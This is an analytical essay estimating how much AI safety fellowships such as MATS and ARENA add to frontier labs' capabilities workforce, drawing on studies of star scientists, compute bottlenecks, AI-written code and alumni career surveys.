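In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. Sudden deaths are unrelated to how the research was going, so they work somewhat like an experiment. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at medical schools and matched almost all of them with similar scientists whose eminent collaborator had not died. They counted publications, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

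After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% compared with the matched group and never recovered. The drop became clear only after three or four years. Output fell most among coauthors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's. It did not fall noticeably more among those with well-connected or influential collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, not just favours.

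The average star in the study had 47 coauthors. If each lost 5 to 8% of their output, together they lost the equivalent of two to four coauthors' work, in addition to the star's own lost output. The table above leaves out such effects, so it may understate what the very best people add. But the stars came from a group that made up about 5% of the profession, so these losses are not limited to one-in-a-thousand talents.

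*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) studies the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. Within two years the universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, many of them among the best in their fields. Waldinger collected the publications of scientists at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared the scientists who lost colleagues with those who did not.

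Scientists who lost a coauthor of average quality became about 13% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry, and productivity fell further if the coauthor was better than average. The dismissal of a coauthor had no effect if the two had not published together in the previous four years. Scientists whose departments lost excellent colleagues did no worse than those in departments that lost nobody, unless they had been writing papers with those colleagues.

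Close collaborators benefit from working with a star, but being in the same building seems not to help, so this only partly supports the idea that a star improves a whole lab. Waldinger also found that universities could not immediately fill most of the vacant posts. Replacements are evidently much harder to find when a profession loses a seventh of its members at once than when one person leaves.

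Both studies track the people around the missing scientist, but not the researchers who started working in the area afterwards. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines who those researchers were, using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who had not yet retired from research. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the affected subfields, as the earlier study would suggest, but people who had never worked with them published considerably more. These newcomers came mostly from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and were more likely than usual to write highly cited papers. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist who was still alive.

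A researcher can therefore be irreplaceable to their team even if the field can replace them. The collaborators did not find another source of the same ideas, but outsiders arrived with different ones. If AI research works this way, losing a star researcher changes the direction of progress more than its speed, and hurts the lab more than the frontier as a whole.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to sciences with a different structure, such as fields where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI looks like one of those fields. An outsider with a good idea about proteins can often try it in an ordinary laboratory, but an outsider with a good idea about training large models may need a lab's permission and a lot of its computing power. That would make stars harder to replace in AI than in biology. However, the frontier labs also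 compete and watch each other's results closely, so if one neglects an approach, another may well try it.

### Where safety graduates fall in the ranking

Safety programmes are selective. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and around 120, or one in 18, received offers. But the acceptance rate shows how fellows compare with other applicants, not with the labs' staff. If the weakest fellow is half as productive as someone at the labs' hiring bar, and fellows' productivity follows the same Pareto curve, only one fellow in eight would clear that bar.

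Heavy tails also mean that a large programme is likely to include someone exceptional. Among MATS's 631 alumni, the best would be almost nine times as productive as the weakest. Critics can reasonably say that a programme this large will probably train a few people near the top of the field, even if its typical graduate is ordinary by the labs' standards.

It is very hard to tell in advance who the best researchers will be. MATS compared what it knew about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them. In the three cohorts it analysed, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well those people did afterwards. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that selectors can hope to spot the people least likely to succeed, but that exact ranking within the top fifth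 is "largely guesswork".

These results probably make selection look worse than it is. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and their applications were all fairly strong, which leaves less variation to explain. Each cohort in the analysis also had only 55 to 67 fellows. The ratings measure knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission as well as technical skill, so they are an imperfect guide to how good someone would be at capabilities work.

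Less formal evidence covers a longer period. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Lawrence Chan, 2023) includes notes from an anonymous senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior people, all already motivated by AI safety when the researcher first met them. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at that meeting and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the first impressions were not too kind or too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points and most ratings were between 5 and 8, so a typical error was large compared with the differences between people. The two who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

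The senior researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, already knowing how things had turned out. That knowledge would tend to pull the remembered ratings towards the later ones, so the real first impressions may have been even less accurate. Some of the change in ratings will also reflect how people developed, which nobody could have seen at a first meeting. Knowing someone longer helps, but less than one might hope. Beth Barnes, who has hired researchers, told Chan that she remained very uncertain even after extended work trials. An AI lab had declined to renew Barnes's fixed-term role and offered her a very junior post as an operations assistant instead. By the time of Chan's article, she was running a project to evaluate AI models.

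Poor prediction matters for replaceability because the model with 1,000 posts assumes that labs know how good everyone is. If a lab can't tell which of two juniors will become exceptional, it has the same chance of getting an exceptional researcher whichever one it hires. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred turns out to be worth ten average researchers. A fellowship graduate who becomes one of these will be irreplaceable five years later, but the candidate they displaced also had a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming one. To judge a programme, we should compare its average graduate with the average person they displace, rather than its most successful graduate with an ordinary researcher.

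This also limits what we can infer about training programmes from the pay offers. Labs make such offers after people have proved themselves and the gap between q and q′ has become visible, but most fellows take their first job before then.

Fellowship graduates might still be better than the people they displace, because a lab can learn more about them from their mentors than it knows about a stranger with a similar CV. Some fellows also have a research record that stands out, as Deitke did. The gap between them and the people they displace should be wider, and wider still for an experienced engineer who retrains in a safety programme and then takes a senior role at a lab.

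A gap of 0 to 0.2 average researchers, the lower half of the table, seems reasonable for a typical new graduate. If j is between 0.1 and 0.5, each such graduate who takes a capabilities job would add about 0.07 to 0.5 of an average frontier researcher. A graduate whom several labs already regard as exceptional could add several researchers' worth of labour, whether or not any lab creates a post.

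## How far progress depends on people, given scarce computing power and AI-written code

If graduates of safety programmes enlarge the frontier labs' research workforce, the effect on the pace of AI depends on s, the elasticity of progress to research labour. Suppose s is 0.4 and the labs have 3,000 researchers in total. Hiring thirty more would increase labour by 1% and speed progress by about 0.4%, a gain of about a day and a half per year. Doubling the staff would speed progress by about a third (2^0.4 is 1.32).

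Adding staff increases a lab's progress less than proportionally, mainly because experiments compete for computing power. Researchers usually have to train models to test an idea for training better ones. If a lab doubles its staff but not its chips, each researcher can run half as many experiments. The new people still help because the lab has more ideas to choose from, but their experiments replace others that were nearly as good. People working in parallel also duplicate effort. Two teams may work on the same bug or find improvements that overlap, and everyone spends more time keeping track of what the others are doing.

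The speed-up probably also fades, because easier discoveries tend to come first and labs that get ahead of schedule reach the harder ones sooner. A permanently larger staff would speed up progress for some years, but progress would then slow towards its old pace, leaving the labs a roughly fixed distance ahead of where they would have been.

### What the labs' own choices suggest

How tightly chips limit the value of staff depends on how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and fitted the equation

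ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

Here K is the computing power a lab uses for research, H is its number of staff, w is their average pay and r is the price of computing power. The slope, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing power per person rises when pay goes up by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, staff and computing power are substitutes, and a lab short of computing power can largely make up for it with people who design experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at zero, adding people doesn't help without more computing power.

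This first version gave a σ of 2.58, so people and chips looked like good substitutes. But useful experiments may have to grow as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu instead measured how many experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

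Both versions start from the same trend, in which labs have spent a growing share of their money on computing and a shrinking share on pay. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest models come to require a hundred times as many calculations. Labs have then bought far more calculations as each became cheaper, as one would expect if computing could replace staff. But an experiment with the largest models now costs ten times as much, and labs that spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising presumably can't do without it.

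Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and their data can't settle it. They did not know how much computing any lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The staff figures include people in operations and product jobs, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

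The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks. The first was less stable than their summary implies. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward. When they calculated the price of computing differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make staff and chips mild complements.

The disagreement over σ matters little for a single trainee. A lab that spends its research budget sensibly will divide it between staff and chips so that the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort. Whatever the value of σ, 1% more staff then raises research effort by 1% multiplied by staff's share of the budget. If staff account for half the budget, effort rises by 0.5%. Subtracting a fifth of that for duplicated work gives an s of 0.4.

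The value of σ matters when labour changes a lot. The table assumes that a lab spends half its research budget on staff and keeps the same chips, and it leaves out duplicated work.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2.58 (substitutes) | Effort if σ = 0.1 (strong complements) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 0.5% more | 0.5% more |
| Twice as much | 47% more | 8% more |
| Ten times as much | 4.6 times as much | 8% more |

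A fellowship's graduates belong in the first row on either view. The other rows are relevant to AI systems that could multiply the labs' research labour.

The even split is only an illustration, and there are two reasons to think it overstates how much staff contribute. When a lab can't get as many chips as it wants, an extra chip is worth more to it than the chip's price, so staff account for a smaller share of the results than of the costs. And if pay has been falling as a share of research spending, s has been falling too.

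### Three imaginary companies

Another way to estimate s is to imagine a lab with far less labour. In their 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland did this to judge how much full automation would speed up AI research. They compared three companies, each with total computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
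|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Like today's labs after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier lab of the near future. AutomatedCorp is a lab whose AI researchers match the best people and work 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They argue that anyone who agrees that having so much less labour would cripple SlowCorp should expect a similar gain from moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They put that gain at 10 times or more, with a best guess of about 20.

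NormalCorp has 50 times as long as SlowCorp and five times the staff, so it has 250 times the labour. If that yields ten times the progress, as in the first guess, the average elasticity s is about 0.42, since 250^0.42 is roughly 10.

Hiring adds people, however, and that raises output less than giving existing staff proportionally more time. In this range the essay in effect gives staff numbers an exponent of 0.7, so five times the staff do about three times the work. The elasticity for staff numbers alone is then about 0.32. A commenter on the essay mentioned an exponent of 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and thought it came from studies of software engineering. That would lower s to 0.2.

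These figures are no more reliable than the guess they are calculated from. Part of the tenfold difference also comes from SlowCorp having no researchers above the median, so the true s should be somewhat lower.

Readers on LessWrong raised two objections that bear on hiring. One was that near-frontier experiments are the real limit on progress, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. The post's reply was that a lab could work at a smaller scale, where it can run many more experiments. The critic answered that some discoveries may be impossible at that scale. For example, nobody would have learned to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from experiments on models as weak as GPT-2.

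The other objection was that labs have adapted to their current mix of staff and chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them. If researchers had always been that scarce, labs would have learned to run more of their experiments automatically, and SlowCorp would do much better. If this objection is right, a sudden loss of staff hurts labs more than a shortage that builds up over years. A training programme changes the supply of engineers gradually, so its long-run effect should be smaller than a comparison with SlowCorp suggests.

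### Where better algorithms came from

Better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Researchers took a small modern language model, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design.

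Two changes mattered far more because their benefits grew with the size of the model. At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They attribute a 3.7-fold gain at the same scale to a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the improvement they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

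A few discoveries produced most of the gain, which partly supports the critics' view. This makes it more plausible that a few people matter a great deal, although it doesn't show whether others would soon have made the same discoveries. The result counts against the critics' view for the typical engineer, because most of the refinements the study tested were worth little, and a lab with twice as many engineers might mainly have produced more small refinements.

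It also suggests that some of the progress usually credited to researchers comes from having more chips. A Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows as both get bigger, so efficiency measured against LSTMs keeps rising as long as labs buy more chips to train larger models, even if nobody invents anything. The benefits of some discoveries may not be visible until somebody tries them at great expense.

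But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend trends from small training runs to ones roughly a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that modest errors in those trends would change the multipliers a lot. They accounted for 3,360-fold of the estimated 22,000-fold gain and did not test better training data. Their analysis ended in 2023, and later advances such as reasoning models may have depended more on people, or on different people.

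Better algorithms are also only part of progress. The estimated 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is a little over four factors of ten, while the computing power used to train models grew by about seven factors of ten over roughly the same decade. Measured this way, algorithms supplied just under 40% of the combined growth. If s is 0.4 for algorithms, it is only about 0.15 for progress as a whole, unless extra staff also help a lab obtain more chips or use them. They probably do to some extent, so a value between 0.1 and 0.4 seems reasonable.

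### Training models and building products

Using a single value of s treats every engineer alike, but an engineer who makes training cheaper affects progress differently from one who works on an app. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours warned against taking jobs that make very large models more efficient to train, unless the person feels "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. The review's list of such work closely followed one from Expert 6, who was slightly more permissive. Expert 6 would avoid work on bottlenecks to human-level AI unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards, and would not make an exception for someone who only wants to learn.

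Scarce computing power makes work that shortens training more valuable. An engineer who does it frees chips for others, whereas one more researcher with an idea to test has to share the existing chips. Whitfill and Wu mention a case in which an AI system did this work. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, which in effect gives a lab 1% more hardware for training.

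Most product engineers, such as those who build billing systems or improve phone apps, do not make the next model easier to train, so their q in the formula is close to zero however good they are at the job. Expert 6 thought that work only loosely related to advanced AI "deserves less scrutiny", even when people can call it capabilities work.

Product work can still speed up research, because a popular product brings in revenue and investment that pay for chips. Expert 6 says one of the main indirect effects of capabilities work is that it encourages others to spend more on training large models. But a lab also needs chips to serve its customers, so a successful launch may take some away from research for a while. An engineer who makes a finished model cheaper to run leaves more chips for research, and so affects it more than the job title suggests.

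Expert 6's categories date from 2022, when it was reasonable to separate work that makes a trained model more useful from work that improves its understanding of the world. Since then, labs have gained a great deal from further training of existing models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step from conventional to reasoning models was comparable to using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training. Fellows who learn to run experiments on finished models may never have trained a large one from scratch, but they are now closer to the frontier than Expert 6's list would suggest.

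### Code that AI writes

All of this assumes that people do the research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which was roughly true then but no longer is. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

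People can still direct or correct much of the work when AI writes most of the code. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of the requests to add code to the company's systems came from AI working on its own, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (无限研究所, 2026). In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work repeatedly or rewrote important parts. Work counted as independent if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so the 88.1% can include both a change that needed three short prompts and one that took an engineer all week.

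Research has not sped up nearly as much as code-writing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development in October. The company credited that model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark, made in an interview, is weaker evidence than the lab's own assessment but more recent.

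A lab can automate nearly all its coding and still gain little speed, because researchers also do other work. If they spend 30% of their time writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 70% still takes as long as before. Research then goes at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast, and less than that if the researchers were already waiting for chips.

On one plausible view, an additional engineer matters less as AI supplies more of the labour. Suppose 1,000 researchers work alongside AI systems that do as much as another 9,000 and can do all the same tasks. One more person then adds a ten-thousandth to the labs' labour instead of a thousandth. A lab that fails to hire someone may also be able to run more AI agents instead. With labour so plentiful, chips would limit research more tightly, especially if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right.

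However, AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that an automated lab would use a fifth of its computing power for this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also describes the limited number of experiments that fixed hardware can run at once as a major obstacle to rapid acceleration, which would probably slow progress but not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion.

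On the second view, each engineer matters more because each directs more work. Suppose a project takes 10 hours of human judgement and 30 hours of coding. In a 40-hour week, an engineer finishes one project. If AI takes over the coding, the same engineer can finish four, so a new hire adds four projects a week instead of one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that require people. As long as some of those tasks remain, cheap AI labour can't make up for a shortage of people to do them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, alongside several kinds of computing power.

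It is easy to overstate how much AI coding tools increase a new hire's effect on progress, because the hire's colleagues have the same tools. Suppose all 1,000 researchers at a lab finish four projects a week instead of one. Another researcher then adds four projects instead of one, but the increase is still 0.1 per cent. This proportional speed-up falls if the lab doesn't have the chips for four times as many experiments. It rises only if human judgement replaces computing power as the main constraint, or if people differ more in how well they direct AI than they did in how well they wrote code.

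Google DeepMind's figures fit the second view better for now, since people still take part in most changes. Anthropic's figures suggest that the first view is quickly becoming more accurate, though the company used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Which view applies probably depends on the engineer. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected AI to take over engineering tasks before it could come up with good ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher quoted by one of the LessWrong commenters, said that many colleagues have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue with very imperfect information.

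A newly trained engineer who can mainly run other people's experiments therefore adds less to a lab than they would have in 2023, though someone who can judge which experiments are worth the computing power may add more. Safety employers look for that judgement too, so a fellowship that successfully teaches it also makes its graduates more useful to a lab's capabilities teams.

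## Where graduates of safety programmes work and what they would have done otherwise

In the formula, c is the change a safety programme makes to the share of its graduates who do capabilities work at a frontier lab. Several programmes have published figures on where their graduates work, but hardly anyone has measured what those people would have done otherwise.

### How many graduates do capabilities work

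In October 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) replied. About half of the respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working or interning on AI capabilities.

MATS later corrected this part of its report. It had first listed five alumni in capabilities work, but two of them had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the other three replied too late to be included in the 1.4%. One of the three described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't seem like capabilities work.

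With the late replies, three of 74 alumni put themselves in this category, or 4%. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate. Even if the original 72 had been a random sample, finding one such person among them would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7%. They were probably not a random sample, since someone who has left safety research has less reason to fill in a survey from MATS. More than 80 alumni never answered. If one in ten of them did capabilities work, the overall share would also be about 7%.

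MATS also followed up the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024. Eighteen replied about five months after it ended. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had not found a job. One had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. Most fellows had hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. Spillover may have stayed low in late 2024 partly because the labs weren't hiring many of these people.

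The newest figures on safety careers are more positive but much less detailed. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS said that about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It gave no response rate or definition, and did not say what the other 20% were doing.

The comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* may hold part of the answer. One commenter argued from the 2024 survey that MATS sends about three people into capabilities work for every 100 it sends into safety jobs. Someone from MATS replied that its longer-term career data show eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% of alumni work in safety, then about 10% work in capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey, though some of them may work at companies other than frontier labs. The MATS commenter was relaxed about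 this, because they now think it would take about 100 median capabilities researchers to cancel out one new safety researcher, compared with the 5 to 10 that MATS suggested in 2023. They gave no calculation for the new figure either.

The largest independent count covers 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. The researcher who compiled it estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on explicit safety teams. He extracted the career data partly with AI tools, judged each case by eye without a formal definition, and warned that the results were rough.

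The estimate could be too low for two reasons. Some of the 647 were still on a fellowship, so they had not yet had a chance to join a lab. Also, four of the nine programmes mainly train people for policy work or journalism. If none of the 30 came from those four, the share among the remaining fellows would be nearly 7%. The estimate could also be too high, because people who work at a lab outside its safety teams may be recruiters, lawyers or security engineers, who do little or no capabilities work.

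Courses that concentrate on engineering could be riskier, because any lab can use what they teach. ARENA, a five-week course in London, trains people to study the inner workings of language models, use reinforcement learning and design evaluations. Its organisers acknowledge that these skills also apply to general AI development, and they select people whom they expect to choose safety. When ARENA asked the 27 participants in its autumn 2025 course about their plans on the last day, 4 had confirmed offers of full-time safety work and 23 were applying for such jobs or planning to. That was too early to show where they ended up. After an earlier course, 2 of 33 participants had become less inclined to work in AI safety, and they would still have left with the skills.

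### Why a count of destinations is not c

In every row of the table, 5 out of 100 graduates do capabilities work at a frontier lab. A programme can't have brought more people into capabilities work than are doing it, so c is at most 0.05. It is lower if some of those graduates would have joined a lab anyway, and lower still if the programme drew other people away from capabilities work.

| Brought in by the programme | Would have done it anyway | Drawn away from it by the programme | c |
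|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −0.03 |

In the last row, eight people would have done capabilities work without the programme and only five do it now. The labs have lost three people, even though a critic could point to five graduates who are helping to build more powerful models. A programme is more likely to resemble this row if it recruits people who were already heading for the labs. (The labs could still gain overall if the one person brought in was more productive than the four drawn away put together.)

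Counts of safety jobs call for the same caution. In spring 2025, 8 of ARENA's 28 participants finished the course with confirmed offers of full-time safety work. Most of the eight already had those offers when they arrived and came to learn skills for the job, so ARENA may have made them better at the work but didn't get them hired.

### What graduates would otherwise have done

The most direct evidence of what graduates would have done otherwise comes from asking them. About a fifth of the MATS fellows from winter 2023–24 said they might have spent that season in a non-alignment job at a technology company. Most technology companies are not frontier labs, although an engineer at such a company could have moved to a lab later.

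The comments that alumni wrote for the 2024 survey suggest that MATS can draw people away from engineering as well as into technical research. One had left a job as a machine learning engineer, at least for a while, and thought they might have become a better engineer by staying, since the technical problems there were harder. Another said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the good.

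Many fellows would probably have tried to work on safety anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. According to Kidd, the realistic alternative to MATS is for junior researchers to apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety researchers, and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

If Kidd is right, few fellows were heading for capabilities jobs, so MATS can't have kept many people out of them. Any who now do capabilities work are also more likely to do it because of the contacts and experience they gained at MATS. The more committed to safety the applicants are, the closer c comes to the ceiling set by the count of destinations. But committed people should also be less likely to take capabilities jobs, which lowers the ceiling.

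Of 342 people who took an online course on AI safety in 2022, 123 later worked roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who had already been doing so. The organisers checked the applications of the other 105 and found that only 20 had shown no interest in a career in AI safety. They believed that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter it, though the course may have helped them get there sooner.

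By this count, the course turned about 6% of its participants towards safety. The organisers were judging their own work, and the figures don't show how many of the 20 would have gone to a frontier lab. But the figures suggest that a safety course mostly speeds up careers people already had in mind, in which case c would be small, whether positive or negative.

A fellowship's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of whatever brought someone to it. In the 2023 survey behind *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were doing or likely to do important work on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 82 named a university group and only six named MATS. The comparison is unfair to MATS, because it was then new and small and the respondents came partly from organisations that Coefficient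 Giving funds. Still, if a student group persuades someone to work on AI and a fellowship then helps them into a lab, the fellowship is responsible for only part of the result.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Graduates' answers about what they would have done otherwise are weak evidence, because they may not know and may want to be kind to a programme they enjoyed. In 2026 a specialist in evaluation audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety, including MATS and ARENA. None had published data on a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort began.

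The auditor proposed an inexpensive remedy. These programmes score their applicants and turn most of them away. Applicants just above the admission cutoff are probably about as able and motivated as those just below it, so a difference in their later careers should mostly be due to the programme. (This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design.) The programmes already have the scores and could find out where people work from public profiles, but they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way.

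The auditor's main measure would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. If a programme also counted capabilities jobs at frontier labs, it could estimate c directly. For example, if 6% of those who narrowly got in took such jobs and 4% of those who narrowly missed out did, c would be 0.02 for people near the cutoff.

An effect that small is very hard to detect. Even a simple comparison needs about 1,500 people on each side, more than twice the number of MATS alumni, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 5% from 3%. Distinguishing 10% from 2% takes only about 130 on each side. Several programmes could therefore pool their records to find out whether spillover is large, but probably not whether a small c is positive or negative.

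Rejected applicants can also join other programmes. About a fifth of the 647 people in the nine-fellowship dataset had done at least one other fellowship, and 33 of the 218 from MATS had done another one first. Comparing MATS participants with rejected applicants would therefore partly measure how MATS differs from rival programmes, but a funder of the whole field needs to know what would happen without any of them.

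The method also doesn't measure the effect on the strongest applicants, who are never near the cutoff. Someone who selects applicants for another programme objected that it mainly exists for the best three people in a cohort of 15. The auditor replied that such people are the most likely to have succeeded without help. That is a good answer if the concern is the programme's benefit, but it is less reassuring about spillover, which may come mostly from a few exceptional people.

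In response to the audit, Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS or its funders. He thought it would require people who understand AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. He also pointed out that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results, and that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster and is less concerned with whether they would have been hired eventually.

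Kidd was more resistant when another commenter suggested admitting some of the best applicants at random. He said that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that they might leave if MATS gave them people they had not picked. The most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd expects AI as capable as people within a few years. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but the auditor's proposal only requires reviewing decisions MATS has already made.

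That proposal is more complicated if each mentor ranks their own applicants, because MATS then has dozens of small cutoffs instead of one. It would have to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down, and combine the results.

### Jobs that mix safety and capabilities work

Even a perfect experiment would need a rule for deciding which jobs are capabilities jobs. The graduate who worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, for example, is hard to classify. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work".

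Kidd's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it to steer models, but it also made them useful enough that people wanted more powerful ones. Kidd is undecided whether this sped up AI unnecessarily.

Expert 8, who answered 80,000 Hours, lists interpretability, robustness and the alignment of current models as areas that plausibly advance both safety and capabilities. Expert 8 adds that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, for instance if it encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have considered too risky. Expert 9 thinks that much of the most promising alignment research also affects capabilities, but that capabilities research rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. If so, counting job titles will understate capabilities work more often than it overstates it.

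Some of the fellowships' projects raise the same problem. A person who had spent time at MATS recalled several that were "just capabilities". They were sure these made up less than a sixth of the total, and thought the share might be as low as one in fifty.

One way to handle mixed jobs is to give safety staff at the labs a small q. Suppose a quarter of a programme's graduates join safety teams at frontier labs, and each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as an average frontier researcher. Their combined contribution would equal that of 2.5% of the graduates doing capabilities work full-time. That is more than half of the 4.5% in the nine-fellowship estimate, which excludes these teams.

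### Changing sides after joining a lab

A survey records where someone works at one moment, and many alumni have had little time to change jobs. People who join a lab's safety team may later move to a capabilities team, or stay on the safety team while their research shifts away from safety.

Expert 1 says that people at capabilities labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that AI alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that wishful thinking and a desire to fit in are a large part of the reason. Expert 1 also describes a slower drift, in which someone stays in a comfortable capabilities job, keeps getting promoted, and "never quite" gets around to the most important safety work. Expert 1's preferred remedy is for alignment researchers to spend part of their careers outside the labs.

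Expert 4 worried that people might lose their concern about AI risk without hearing a good argument against it, and suggested keeping friends who still worry about the risk and continuing to read new work on it. Expert 4 would lean towards taking a capabilities job to build skills with those precautions in place, and against it otherwise.

A critic who advises software engineers never to work at a frontier lab thinks that safety researchers can end up advancing capabilities without changing jobs or being forced to, because labs favour safety research that helps them keep building larger models. Labs can put a technique for controlling a model's output straight into the next product, and they can use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for improving the model. The critic concludes that most of the labs' safety work enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems.

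People also move in the other direction. Expert 1 expects that employees can often steer a capabilities job towards safety projects. The critic acknowledges that many safety-minded staff left OpenAI, some because they thought they could do better work elsewhere. None of these writers gives figures for how often people switch.

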